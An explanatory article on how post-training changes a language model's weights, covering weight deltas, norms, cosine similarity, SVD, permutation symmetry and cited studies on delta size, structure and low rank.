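# What post-training changes in the weights of a language model

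## What is a weight delta, and what would an added mechanism look like in it?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, hold everything it has learned, and training repeatedly adjusts them. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict a vast body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it further, on much less data, to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and reason at length.

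The difference between a base model and a post-trained one is obvious in use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a stray search term and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the years in office, then stops.

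Post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives a weight delta, which contains everything the training did to the network. The delta is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. They might amount to a separate mechanism that training added to the existing network, or to many small adjustments to mechanisms that pretraining had already built.

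### The matrices in a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same design. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) edits, has 28 blocks. The network carries a vector for every token, which researchers call the residual stream. In this model the vector is 1,536 numbers long. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in.

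The first half of a block, attention, moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into two shorter vectors, its query and its key. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key sets how strongly the later token draws on the earlier one. The value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix writes it into the later token's residual stream. Every block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

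The second half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and has three matrices, called gate (G), up (U) and down (D). Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write it as D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where x is the vector from the residual stream, σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the Qwen model, G and U each expand 1,536 numbers to 8,960, and D brings them back to 1,536. Each of the 8,960 numbers in the middle is a neuron, which has one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. The rows determine when the neuron is active, and the column is what it then adds to the residual stream.

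So only two of the seven matrices, attention output and MLP down, write into the residual stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls these two writers and the other five readers. Training can alter what a head or neuron responds to by changing a reader, or what it adds to the residual stream by changing a writer. Very large models often replace the single MLP with many, which gives the delta more pieces of the same kind. For example, most layers of the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) have 192 expert MLPs, 8 of which run for each token, plus one more that always runs.

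### The order of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the usual sequence of training stages and publishes the weights from each one. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining used another 100 billion. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens, trained Olmo 3 to handle long documents. These three stages produce the base model.

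Post-training then usually has three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers written in advance.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With an automatic check as the score, such as whether the final number is right, the name is RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

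This order is common, but not universal. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts RL before DPO and finishes with a stage that aligns the model to a charter. The K2-Horizon team trained five separate RL experts from one midtrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights), merged them, and then ran SFT. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Whatever the order, each stage has a starting checkpoint and a final one. For every matrix W the weight delta of the stage is

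ΔW = W_after − W_before.

If each training stage starts from the final weights of the previous one, the total change from base to finished model equals the SFT delta plus the DPO delta plus the RL delta. A researcher can therefore examine one stage at a time if the developer released the intermediate checkpoints.

Developers often don't release both the base model and the post-trained model, and outside researchers need both to compute a weight delta. Companies that offer a model only through an interface publish no weights at all, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that such models come with no base version to compare against. Some open releases also lack a base model, and Ettinger and colleagues mention Qwen 3 32B as an example. What researchers know about weight deltas comes from open models, most of which are much smaller than the ones companies sell.

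### Measuring the difference between two matrices

A toy matrix can illustrate the three main tools. Suppose W_before has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and training changes them to (3.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 4.2). Subtracting the old weights from the new gives a delta with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2).

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is √(9 + 16) = 5 for W_before and √0.10 ≈ 0.316 for the delta, so the delta is 0.316/5, or about 6.3%, of the size of W_before.

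Cosine similarity measures whether two matrices point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the matrices before and after training, the cosine similarity is 26.4/(5 × 5.282) ≈ 0.9996. It is not very sensitive to small changes, since even a 6.3% change at right angles to the old weights would have given 0.998. It also cannot detect uniform scaling by any positive factor, which leaves it at exactly 1. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, reports relative Frobenius size next to cosine for this reason.

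The third tool, singular value decomposition (SVD), shows what a matrix does to its input. It splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input along one direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u. Both v and u have length 1, and the singular value σ gives the strength. The toy delta has two pieces. An input of (1, 1) comes out as (0.3, 0.3), so σ₁ = 0.3. An input of (1, −1) comes out as (0.1, −0.1), so σ₂ = 0.1. As matrices, the first piece has 0.15 in all four entries, the second has rows (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05), and their sum is the delta.

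The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, here 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The first piece therefore holds 90% of the delta's squared norm, usually called its energy. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, which is 2 here even though the first piece holds most of the energy.

### Why the two models must share an ancestor

All of this assumes that entry (5, 17) of a matrix plays the same role in both models. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. If two neurons of an MLP exchange their rows in G, their rows in U and their columns in D, the network adds up the same contributions in a different order, and its output is the same for every input.

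*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with the observation that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it computes. In a plain network, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons of one layer, this means replacing that layer's weights W with PW and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so applying P before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ then cancels P. A three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10^3498 such reorderings, and only the random seed determines which one a training run ends up with.

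In the toy example, swapping the two rows of W_before gives (0, 4) and (3, 0). If we also swap the next layer's columns to match, the network does exactly what it did before. But the delta now has rows (−3, 4) and (3, −4), and its norm is 7.07, larger than that of W_before. The cosine between W_before and the swapped matrix drops to 0. Because the delta's two rows are exact opposites, it also has rank 1, which is what someone looking for a compact new mechanism would hope to see.

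Wang ran the same check on a real model by randomly shuffling the 8,960 MLP neurons in block 14 of the base Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output changed by at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error, but the average cosine between the block's MLP matrices and those of the post-trained model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in three models lowered the attention cosine from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

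Like reordering, rescaling can change the weights without changing the model's output: the scales in a block's normalisation step are multiplied by arbitrary factors, and the matrices applied to its output are divided by the same factors. With random factors between 0.5 and 2, Wang still measured a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97, but the relative Frobenius difference grew by a factor of 7 to 23. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also includes rotations among these changes, since they don't affect the normalisation used in most current models.

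The cosine similarity between the weights of a base model and its post-trained version is nearly perfect because post-training starts from the base weights and moves in small steps, not because the two models share an architecture. Nothing in the post-training objective rewards swapping two neurons, so neuron 4,012 in the post-trained model still corresponds to neuron 4,012 in the base model. Subtracting the base weights therefore shows how each neuron's weights changed.

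Two models that started from different random weights have no such correspondence. Zhu and colleagues count them as independent even if they trained on identical data, or if one learned by imitating the other's outputs. Subtracting a student model's weights from those of an unrelated teacher gives nothing interpretable, even if the two models answer alike. When one model does inherit its weights from another, the relationship remains detectable after long further training. Zhu and colleagues' tests identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models of the Llama 2 architecture, and one of those models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2.

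In practice, it is easy to subtract the wrong parent model. *Coopshift* (2026) gives the example of InternLM2, whose developers released two models that could be taken for the base. The SFT version was trained from one of them. The other had further pretraining, and subtracting it by mistake would mix the effects of that pretraining into the delta.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a worse case. The main released base model of OLMo 2 1B and the released SFT model have a cosine of 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so they do not even share an initialisation. The SFT model's real parent seems to be a midtraining checkpoint on a side branch of the release, whose cosine with the SFT model is 0.995. Altaf could not say why the main base model differs. The difference between the main base model and the SFT model is meaningless, yet its energy was about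 as concentrated in a few directions as that of the true SFT delta. Because a delta can look structured even when neither model was trained from the other, the cosine check has to come first.

### Two views and four tests

For any input x, W_after x = W_before x + ΔW x, so any weight change can be described as an extra part running in parallel with the old matrix. That description is therefore not evidence that training added a mechanism. If training scaled a whole matrix up by 10%, for example, the "extra part" would be the old matrix multiplied by 0.1. To be meaningfully different, the two views have to differ in something one can test.

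On the *added mechanism* view, post-training installs a separable new part that produces the new behaviour. The clearest examples are models edited by hand rather than trained. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes sixteen such models, made from two Qwen3.5 models. Each one's delta from its base is zero outside a few named matrices, so any new behaviour must come from the edit.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied trained models in small synthetic settings and found that fine-tuning rarely altered their underlying capabilities. The models typically learned a minimal "wrapper" over these capabilities, and a few steps of further training could restore a capability that seemed lost.

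On the *diffuse reweighting* view, post-training makes many small changes that strengthen, weaken or redirect computations already in the base model. Under Lambert's similar "elicitation" theory, post-training amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already had. He expects the theory to hold only for light post-training recipes, now that RL takes a growing share of the computing budget at the frontier. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that the earlier finding that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms may not carry over to tasks on which the base model starts out poor. This objection is fair, because a model that is already good at a task has little need for new mechanisms.

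The difference between Llama's rambling and Tülu's short answer can illustrate what the views predict. Suppose training had added a mechanism for stopping once the question is answered.

That mechanism should be *separable*, meaning that if we keep a small part of the delta and reset every other weight to its base value, the model should still stop on time. If the change is diffuse, no small part is enough, and the behaviour fades gradually as we remove more of the delta. Two different small parts might each be enough, so we should also try removing only the part we kept to see whether the behaviour disappears.

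An added mechanism should also be *specific*, meaning that removing it should bring back the rambling without affecting the model's arithmetic or French. Under diffuse reweighting, the same small changes support many behaviours, so removing some of the changes damages several behaviours. How far the result can be trusted depends on how wide a range of other abilities the experimenter measures.

A real mechanism should be *portable*, meaning that it should work when added by itself to another model that lacks the behaviour. A failed transfer is stronger evidence against a self-contained mechanism than a successful transfer is for one, because models trained from the same base share underlying machinery, and a small change to that machinery may also transfer between them.

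Finally, an added mechanism should be *new*, meaning that the base model lacks it. Behavioural tests alone can't establish this, because a base model can contain a computation but fail to use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models to decode whether a negated statement was true. Their accuracy was at or near ceiling in every model, yet several base models answered the question badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

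Midtraining complicates the comparison further, because the "base model" may already have been trained on the kind of data used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in their midtraining, and the K2-Horizon team included agent transcripts already in the chat format.

A delta can pass some of the four tests and fail others. The wrapper is a mixed case because it is a small learned piece that would be useless without the old capabilities beneath it. SFT might reweight existing mechanisms while a long RL run adds a new one, or one behaviour might have its own part of the delta while the rest is diffuse.

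A delta's rank and sparsity can't replace the tests either. A low-rank delta isn't necessarily a compact mechanism. The rank-1 piece of the toy delta changed all four weights, and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by restricting each delta to a product of two thin matrices, can put a low-rank change into every layer of a network. A sparse delta can also have full rank. For example, changing every weight on the diagonal of a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix, and no others, changes only one weight in 1,536 but produces a full-rank delta.

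The direction of a weight change may be more informative than its size or rank. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) found that direction, measured in the coordinates of the residual stream, separates the stages of training more sharply than either. Much of that evidence comes from one small model, and a direction still has to pass the four tests before anyone can call it a mechanism.

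## How large is the change, and what does it do to each weight matrix?

Measuring the size of a weight delta takes only a subtraction and a norm. Wang did this for eight pairs of base and instruct models, "instruct" being the usual label for a release that a developer has post-trained to follow instructions. The models come from four families and have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each transformer block, Wang averaged two quantities over the block's K weight arrays:

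sim = (1/K) Σₖ cos(Wₖ, Wₖ′)

ε = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Wₖ′ − Wₖ‖ / ‖Wₖ‖

Here Wₖ is an array before post-training, Wₖ′ is the same array afterwards, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. So sim is the average cosine similarity, and ε is the average size of the change relative to the old weights.

| Model | Mean relative change ε | Cosine across blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | above 0.999 |
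| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.990–0.995 |

The smallest values are rough. When Wang recomputed three of the averages for an appendix, Mistral came out at 0.016 and Qwen2.5-3B at 0.007, which reverses their order. But it is clear enough that an instruct model's weights differ from its base model's by somewhere between 1% and 16%.

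The change is also widespread. Of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B, only two are identical before and after post-training, and both are small bias vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 arrays are identical. (One altered weight is enough to make an array count as changed, so this doesn't mean that every weight moved.)

A delta of about 1% can visibly change a model's behaviour. Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the instruct version of Mistral with those of the base model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (from 61.1% to 61.5%), while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. On a dozen open-ended prompts, the model went back to continuing the text instead of following the instruction.

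### Are the blocks interchangeable?

Two sets of weights can be close without being interchangeable. To test this, Wang moved one block at a time in a straight line from its instruct weights to its base weights, in ten equal steps, keeping the other blocks fixed. At each step, Wang measured the model's loss on Wikipedia text in nats. One extra nat means that the typical probability of the correct next token is 2.7 times lower.

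In four of the five instruct models Wang tested this way, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, moving any single block never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats at any point along its path. Moving all the blocks together lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.09 nats at the base end, as expected, since base models are trained to predict ordinary text.

Llama-3.2-1B behaved differently. Moving its first block raised the loss by about 0.15 nats and moving its last raised it by 2.76, while moving the blocks in between barely changed it. When Wang moved all the blocks together, the loss rose from 3.22 nats to 5.91 at the base weights. An intact base model should predict Wikipedia text better than that. Wang describes moving only the blocks, so a likely explanation is that the base model's blocks did not fit the instruct model's token embeddings and output layer.

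Further pretraining changed the weights more in the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5, which Qwen's developers made by training the base model on large amounts of code or mathematics. In the four that Wang examined, the cosine with the original base fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, and the relative change rose to between 0.31 and 0.83. Putting a single base block into the 1.5B Coder model raised the loss by as much as 9.1 nats, and doing the same in the Math model raised it by as much as 6.5. Two models can therefore share an ancestor without having interchangeable blocks. Wang points out that all four models come from one family, so they don't establish a universal boundary.

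Ordinary post-training leaves the weights close to those of the base model. This closeness alone doesn't favour either diffuse reweighting or a compact new mechanism, because we would expect it from diffuse reweighting, and a compact new mechanism could also have a small norm.

### Which stage moves the weights most?

Wang links the large deltas of the Llama 3.2 models to heavier RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences). Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has the smallest delta, was post-trained mostly with SFT. But the eight models also differ in architecture, size and training data, and Wang acknowledges that only controlled studies could separate these effects.

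Even within one model family, the recipe can greatly affect the size of the change. The difference between the instruct and base versions is 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B and 0.049 for Gemma-2-2B, released four months later. For Mistral, it fell from 0.140 to 0.006 between versions 0.1 and 0.3, while for Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

Wang also found that models with larger deltas tended to gain more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.82. With only eight models, this is suggestive at best, especially since each score has noise of about 1.2 points and instruction training is not meant to improve MMLU scores.

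A more direct reason to doubt the RLHF explanation is that RL usually changes the weights very little in models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and RL changed them by less than half a percent each. The total change from base to final model is nearly the same size as the change from SFT alone.

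The pattern also holds for models other than OLMo. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured 29 training stages in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Eleven SFT stages changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, with a median of 7.3%. Twelve later stages of RL or preference training changed them by 0.03% to 0.7%. If Meta's training was similar, heavier RLHF can't explain the changes of 11% and 16% in the Llama 3.2 models.

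Starting RL directly from a base model doesn't make much difference to the size of the change. Four such runs changed the weights by 0.1% to 0.5%, but two others, on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, changed them by about 8%. The 14B result looks suspicious because an SFT run from the same starting point produced a delta of nearly the same size and direction. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that data and compute matter more than the choice between SFT and RL, but they may have subtracted the wrong parent model. They list Qwen3-14B, which is itself post-trained, as the starting point, although Qwen also released a separate base version. If the runs started from the base version, both deltas would contain the same large error.

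Longer SFT also changes the weights more. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 passes through mathematics training data. The longer run moved the weights much further, with sharp spikes in a small subset of them, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. The RL that followed moved the weights far less than SFT had. A large delta can be a sign of overtraining, and its size is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed.

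### One scaling factor and one rotation

A delta of a given size could do many things inside a matrix. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, propose a strikingly simple description. They apply the SVD to the full weight matrix W, before and after post-training, instead of to the delta:

W = UΣVᵀ

Here the columns of V and U are the paired input and output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values.

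They first claim that post-training multiplies nearly all the singular values by one shared factor, α. To check this, they divided each singular value of the post-trained matrix by the one of the same rank in the base matrix. They did this for instruct models and for reasoning models that DeepSeek trained by SFT on long solutions written by its much larger R1 model. The table gives the average ratios for the top 90% of singular values.

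| Base model | Instruct version | Reasoning version, except attention output | Reasoning version, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ratios vary little across layers, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.005. For reference, when He and Cao compared the same base model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard deviation reached 0.17.

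Their second claim concerns the directions. They computed U_baseᵀU_post, which describes how the output directions have turned, and V_baseᵀV_post, which does the same for the input directions. Apart from arbitrary signs, the two matrices were nearly equal. If Q stands for this common rotation, the whole effect of post-training on a matrix is approximately

W_post ≈ (U_base Q)(αΣ_base)(V_base Q)ᵀ

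On this account, post-training rotates the existing input and output directions together and adjusts their overall strength, but builds nothing new. This is why, He and Cao conclude, post-training depends on abilities the model gained in pretraining. They report the same pattern in three RL-trained models and in several other architectures.

One test of the scaling claim replaced the singular values of each post-trained model with those of its base model, multiplied by a factor rounded to one decimal place. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, before the swap and 85.6% after it. On the harder MATH-500, its score fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. When the scaled singular values came from Qwen2.5-1.5B instead, it scored zero on both tests.

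For the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the rounded factor is 1.0, so the test restored the base model's singular values. Scores barely changed on most benchmarks, so changes in singular values contribute little to those two models' performance. The DeepSeek models often improved after the swap, but this may be partly because He and Cao cut off answers at 1,024 tokens and the edited models often wrote shorter answers.

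He and Cao interpret the scaling as a temperature control. Multiplying the query and key matrices by α multiplies the attention scores by α². With α near 0.91, the scores shrink to about 82% of their original size, and attention spreads more evenly over earlier tokens. The effect seems mild, because restoring the base model's singular values barely changed how spread out attention was in most of the models they checked.

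One test of the rotation restored the base model's directions on one side of every attention matrix and left the other side rotated. Every model then produced nonsense and scored zero. Rotating the restored side by Q, the rotation measured on the other side, brought the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B back to 84.5% on GSM8K, but only to 41.3% on MMLU, compared with 48.0% before the test. Similar repairs to the MLP matrices were less reliable, and one made the 14B reasoning model collapse.

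### How much of this would any small change produce?

Weyl's inequality explains part of the first claim. It states that adding ΔW to W can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. The toy matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has singular values 4 and 3, and the largest singular value of its ΔW is 0.3. After training, its singular values are 4.21 and 3.19, so they moved by 0.21 and 0.19, both less than 0.3. When ΔW is small, the large singular values have to stay roughly where they were, whatever the model learned in training.

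All the singular values of the Qwen2.5-Math models shrank by the same 10%, which Weyl's inequality does not explain. The cause may be weight decay, which many training recipes use. It multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 at each step, and enough of it would produce this pattern. The enlarged attention-output matrices are harder to explain. All four reasoning models in the table come from DeepSeek, so the factor of about 1.4 could reflect DeepSeek's recipe rather than reasoning.

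The shared rotation is also less surprising than it looks. Let P = U_baseᵀ ΔW V_base, which is the delta written in the base matrix's own directions. For a small delta, standard perturbation theory gives the angle by which directions i and j mix. Up to sign, the average of the angles on the left and right is

(Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ) / 2(σᵢ − σⱼ)

and the difference between them is

(Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ).

When two singular values are close, only the first denominator is tiny, so the shared turn is large and the difference is small, even if ΔW is random.

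For example, suppose the upper-right entry of a matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3.8) changes from 0 to 0.1. The change is less than 2% in size and has no special structure, yet it turns the output directions by about 13 degrees and the input directions by about 14. Real weight matrices have hundreds or thousands of singular values, many close together. He and Cao also observed that the directions with the largest singular values hardly turned, which fits this explanation, since those values tend to be further apart.

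It also changes what their ablation shows. In the small example, turning back the input directions but not the output directions changes the matrix by about 1.3, thirteen times the size of the original change. An edit like that breaks the pairing between inputs and outputs from pretraining. The model's nonsense output therefore shows that the pairing matters, but not that the rotation contains what the model learned in post-training.

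He and Cao did not run the obvious control, a random delta of the same size. They compared against another base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is separated from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by a long run of further pretraining. Wang measured a cosine of only 0.53 between those two models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its size. He and Cao's formula does predict that P would be a symmetric matrix if both sides turned by exactly the same Q, which is a stricter test that a random delta would fail.

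### The delta in the base model's own directions

Qi and colleagues use the matrix P to split each delta into three parts:

- The **diagonal part** changes the strength of existing pairs of input and output directions. They call this reshaping.
- The **off-diagonal part** connects an existing input direction to a different output direction. They call this rotation.
- The **null part** is whatever remains of ΔW outside the directions in U_base and V_base. They call this routing, and it exists only in matrices that aren't square.

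In the toy example, the base matrix's directions are the coordinate axes, so P has the same entries as the delta, though possibly in a different order. The two entries of 0.2 form the diagonal part and account for 80% of the energy, while the two entries of 0.1 form the off-diagonal part and account for the rest. There is no null part because the matrix is square.

Using the base model's directions for every delta lets researchers compare SFT and RL deltas directly when both models come from the same base. The three parts also add up exactly to ΔW, so researchers can remove one and run the model without it. If post-training only multiplied a matrix by α, that matrix's whole delta would be diagonal.

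The diagonal part held at most 1.1% of the delta's energy in every stage that Qi and colleagues examined, except for two heavy SFT runs, where it held 15% and 20%. The other two parts held the rest. The researchers interpret this as a sign that post-training reroutes existing computations and makes layers use directions they had not used before.

That split also needs to be compared with that of a random delta. In OLMo 2 7B, the attention matrices are square and each MLP matrix measures 4,096 by 11,008. A random delta would put 1 − 4,096/11,008, or 63%, of its energy into the null part of each MLP matrix and none into that of an attention matrix. Averaged over the seven matrices in a block, the null share would be 27%, close to the 26.5% measured for the model's SFT delta. The size of the null part therefore follows almost entirely from the shapes of the matrices and is not evidence that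 training concentrates changes in unused directions. Chance does not explain the diagonal shares of 15% and 20%, however, because a random delta would put only about 0.02% of its energy into the diagonal part of a square matrix 4,096 wide.

Qi and colleagues then removed the diagonal part and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the score by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. This is weak evidence that changes in singular values don't matter, because for most of these stages the test removed 1% of the delta or less. When they removed a random piece of the same size instead, the effect was equally hard to distinguish from noise.

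Only the two heavy SFT runs allow a proper comparison. In Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random piece of the same size lowered it by 15.2, so the diagonal part, though large, was relatively unimportant. The other run was DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model, which He and Cao also studied. Removing its diagonal part lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 28.9%, and removing a random piece of the same size lowered it less.

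Without the diagonal part, the DeepSeek model kept changing course and often never reached an answer. It wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per response, up from 46. He and Cao had suggested that the enlarged attention-output matrices make long reasoning more likely by lowering the chance that the model ends its response. Removing the diagonal part should undo most of that enlargement, yet the model rambled more. This counts against their explanation but doesn't settle what the attention-output matrices do, because Qi and colleagues edited all seven kinds of matrix at once.

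### A random delta of the same size

Altaf ran the kind of control that He and Cao's study lacks. The target was a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which introduced an editing method called Timber. By Altaf's account, Wu and colleagues measured the effective rank of the weight matrices in several Llama and Qwen3 models. Effective rank is a soft count of the directions a matrix uses:

exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ

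It is highest when all singular values are equal and falls as a few of them come to dominate. Wu and colleagues found it was about 85% of the maximum and barely changed with post-training. They took this as evidence from the weights that post-training is superficial, in line with an earlier hypothesis that alignment training mostly teaches a model what style to answer in.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and found that post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then added random noise to every attention and MLP matrix of the smaller base model, scaled to match the size of the change that post-training had made to each matrix. In another version, the noise also had exactly the same singular values as the real change, so only its directions were random.

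| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base + random delta (two draws) | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (base + real delta) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

All of these deltas leave the effective rank almost unchanged, but only the real one leaves a model that can still do arithmetic. Because effective rank doesn't distinguish a working assistant from a broken model, it can't show that post-training is superficial. Altaf adds that the result doesn't show that post-training is deep either.

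The same caution applies to He and Cao's finding that post-training preserves the singular values, and to Qi and colleagues' finding that the lists of singular values before and after have a cosine above 0.9999 at every stage. A matrix can keep nearly the same singular values while the model loses most of its ability. Loss on Wikipedia text, which Wang used for the interpolation test, is also an unreliable guide to ability. In Altaf's experiment, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with a random delta, which left the model unable to do arithmetic, and to 50.1 with the real delta, which gives the instruct model.

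The real deltas differ from random noise, though. Across seven pairs of base and instruct models, they changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random deltas of the same size did. The third row of the table gives the clearest evidence. The delta there had the same size and singular values as the real one but different directions, and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 5.8%.

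## Is the weight delta low-rank?

A delta's singular values show whether post-training changed the weights in a few directions or in hundreds, but they don't explain what the model learned. Many researchers used to expect a low-rank delta, which a compact added mechanism could well produce.

### Where the expectation came from

The idea began with a puzzle about small datasets: a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a task from a few thousand labelled examples without merely memorising them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that fine-tuning is a much smaller problem than the number of weights suggests. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, z, which a fixed random map P spread over all the weights:

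θ = θ₀ + Pz

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, it was only 207 on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training pairs. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it was 774. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient, since a model that always answers yes would be right on about two thirds of the MRPC pairs.

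Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on. They concluded that pretraining gives a model a framework for specifying new tasks with very little information. This fits the diffuse reweighting view, in which the model has already learned most of what it needs before fine-tuning starts.

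A delta with a low intrinsic dimension can still have full rank. With d = 1, the delta of each matrix would be a fixed random matrix multiplied by a single trainable number, and a random matrix has full rank. Conversely, a rank-1 delta for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 2,047 free parameters.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesised in *LoRA* that weight changes in fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank", and they designed a training method that enforces low rank. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds a learned product BA to it. B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the delta BA has rank at most r. Each attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million weights, but a rank-1 change to it can be stored in fewer than 25,000 numbers.

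Rank-1 changes to GPT-3's query and value matrices worked surprisingly well. On WikiSQL, a test of translating questions into database queries, rank 1 scored 73.4%, rank 64 scored 73.5%, and full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, scored 73.8%. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rank 1 scored 91.3% and full fine-tuning scored 89.5%. Adapters (the trained pairs of B and A) of rank 8 and rank 64 shared only about one strong direction, so Hu and colleagues suspected that the other directions were mostly noise.

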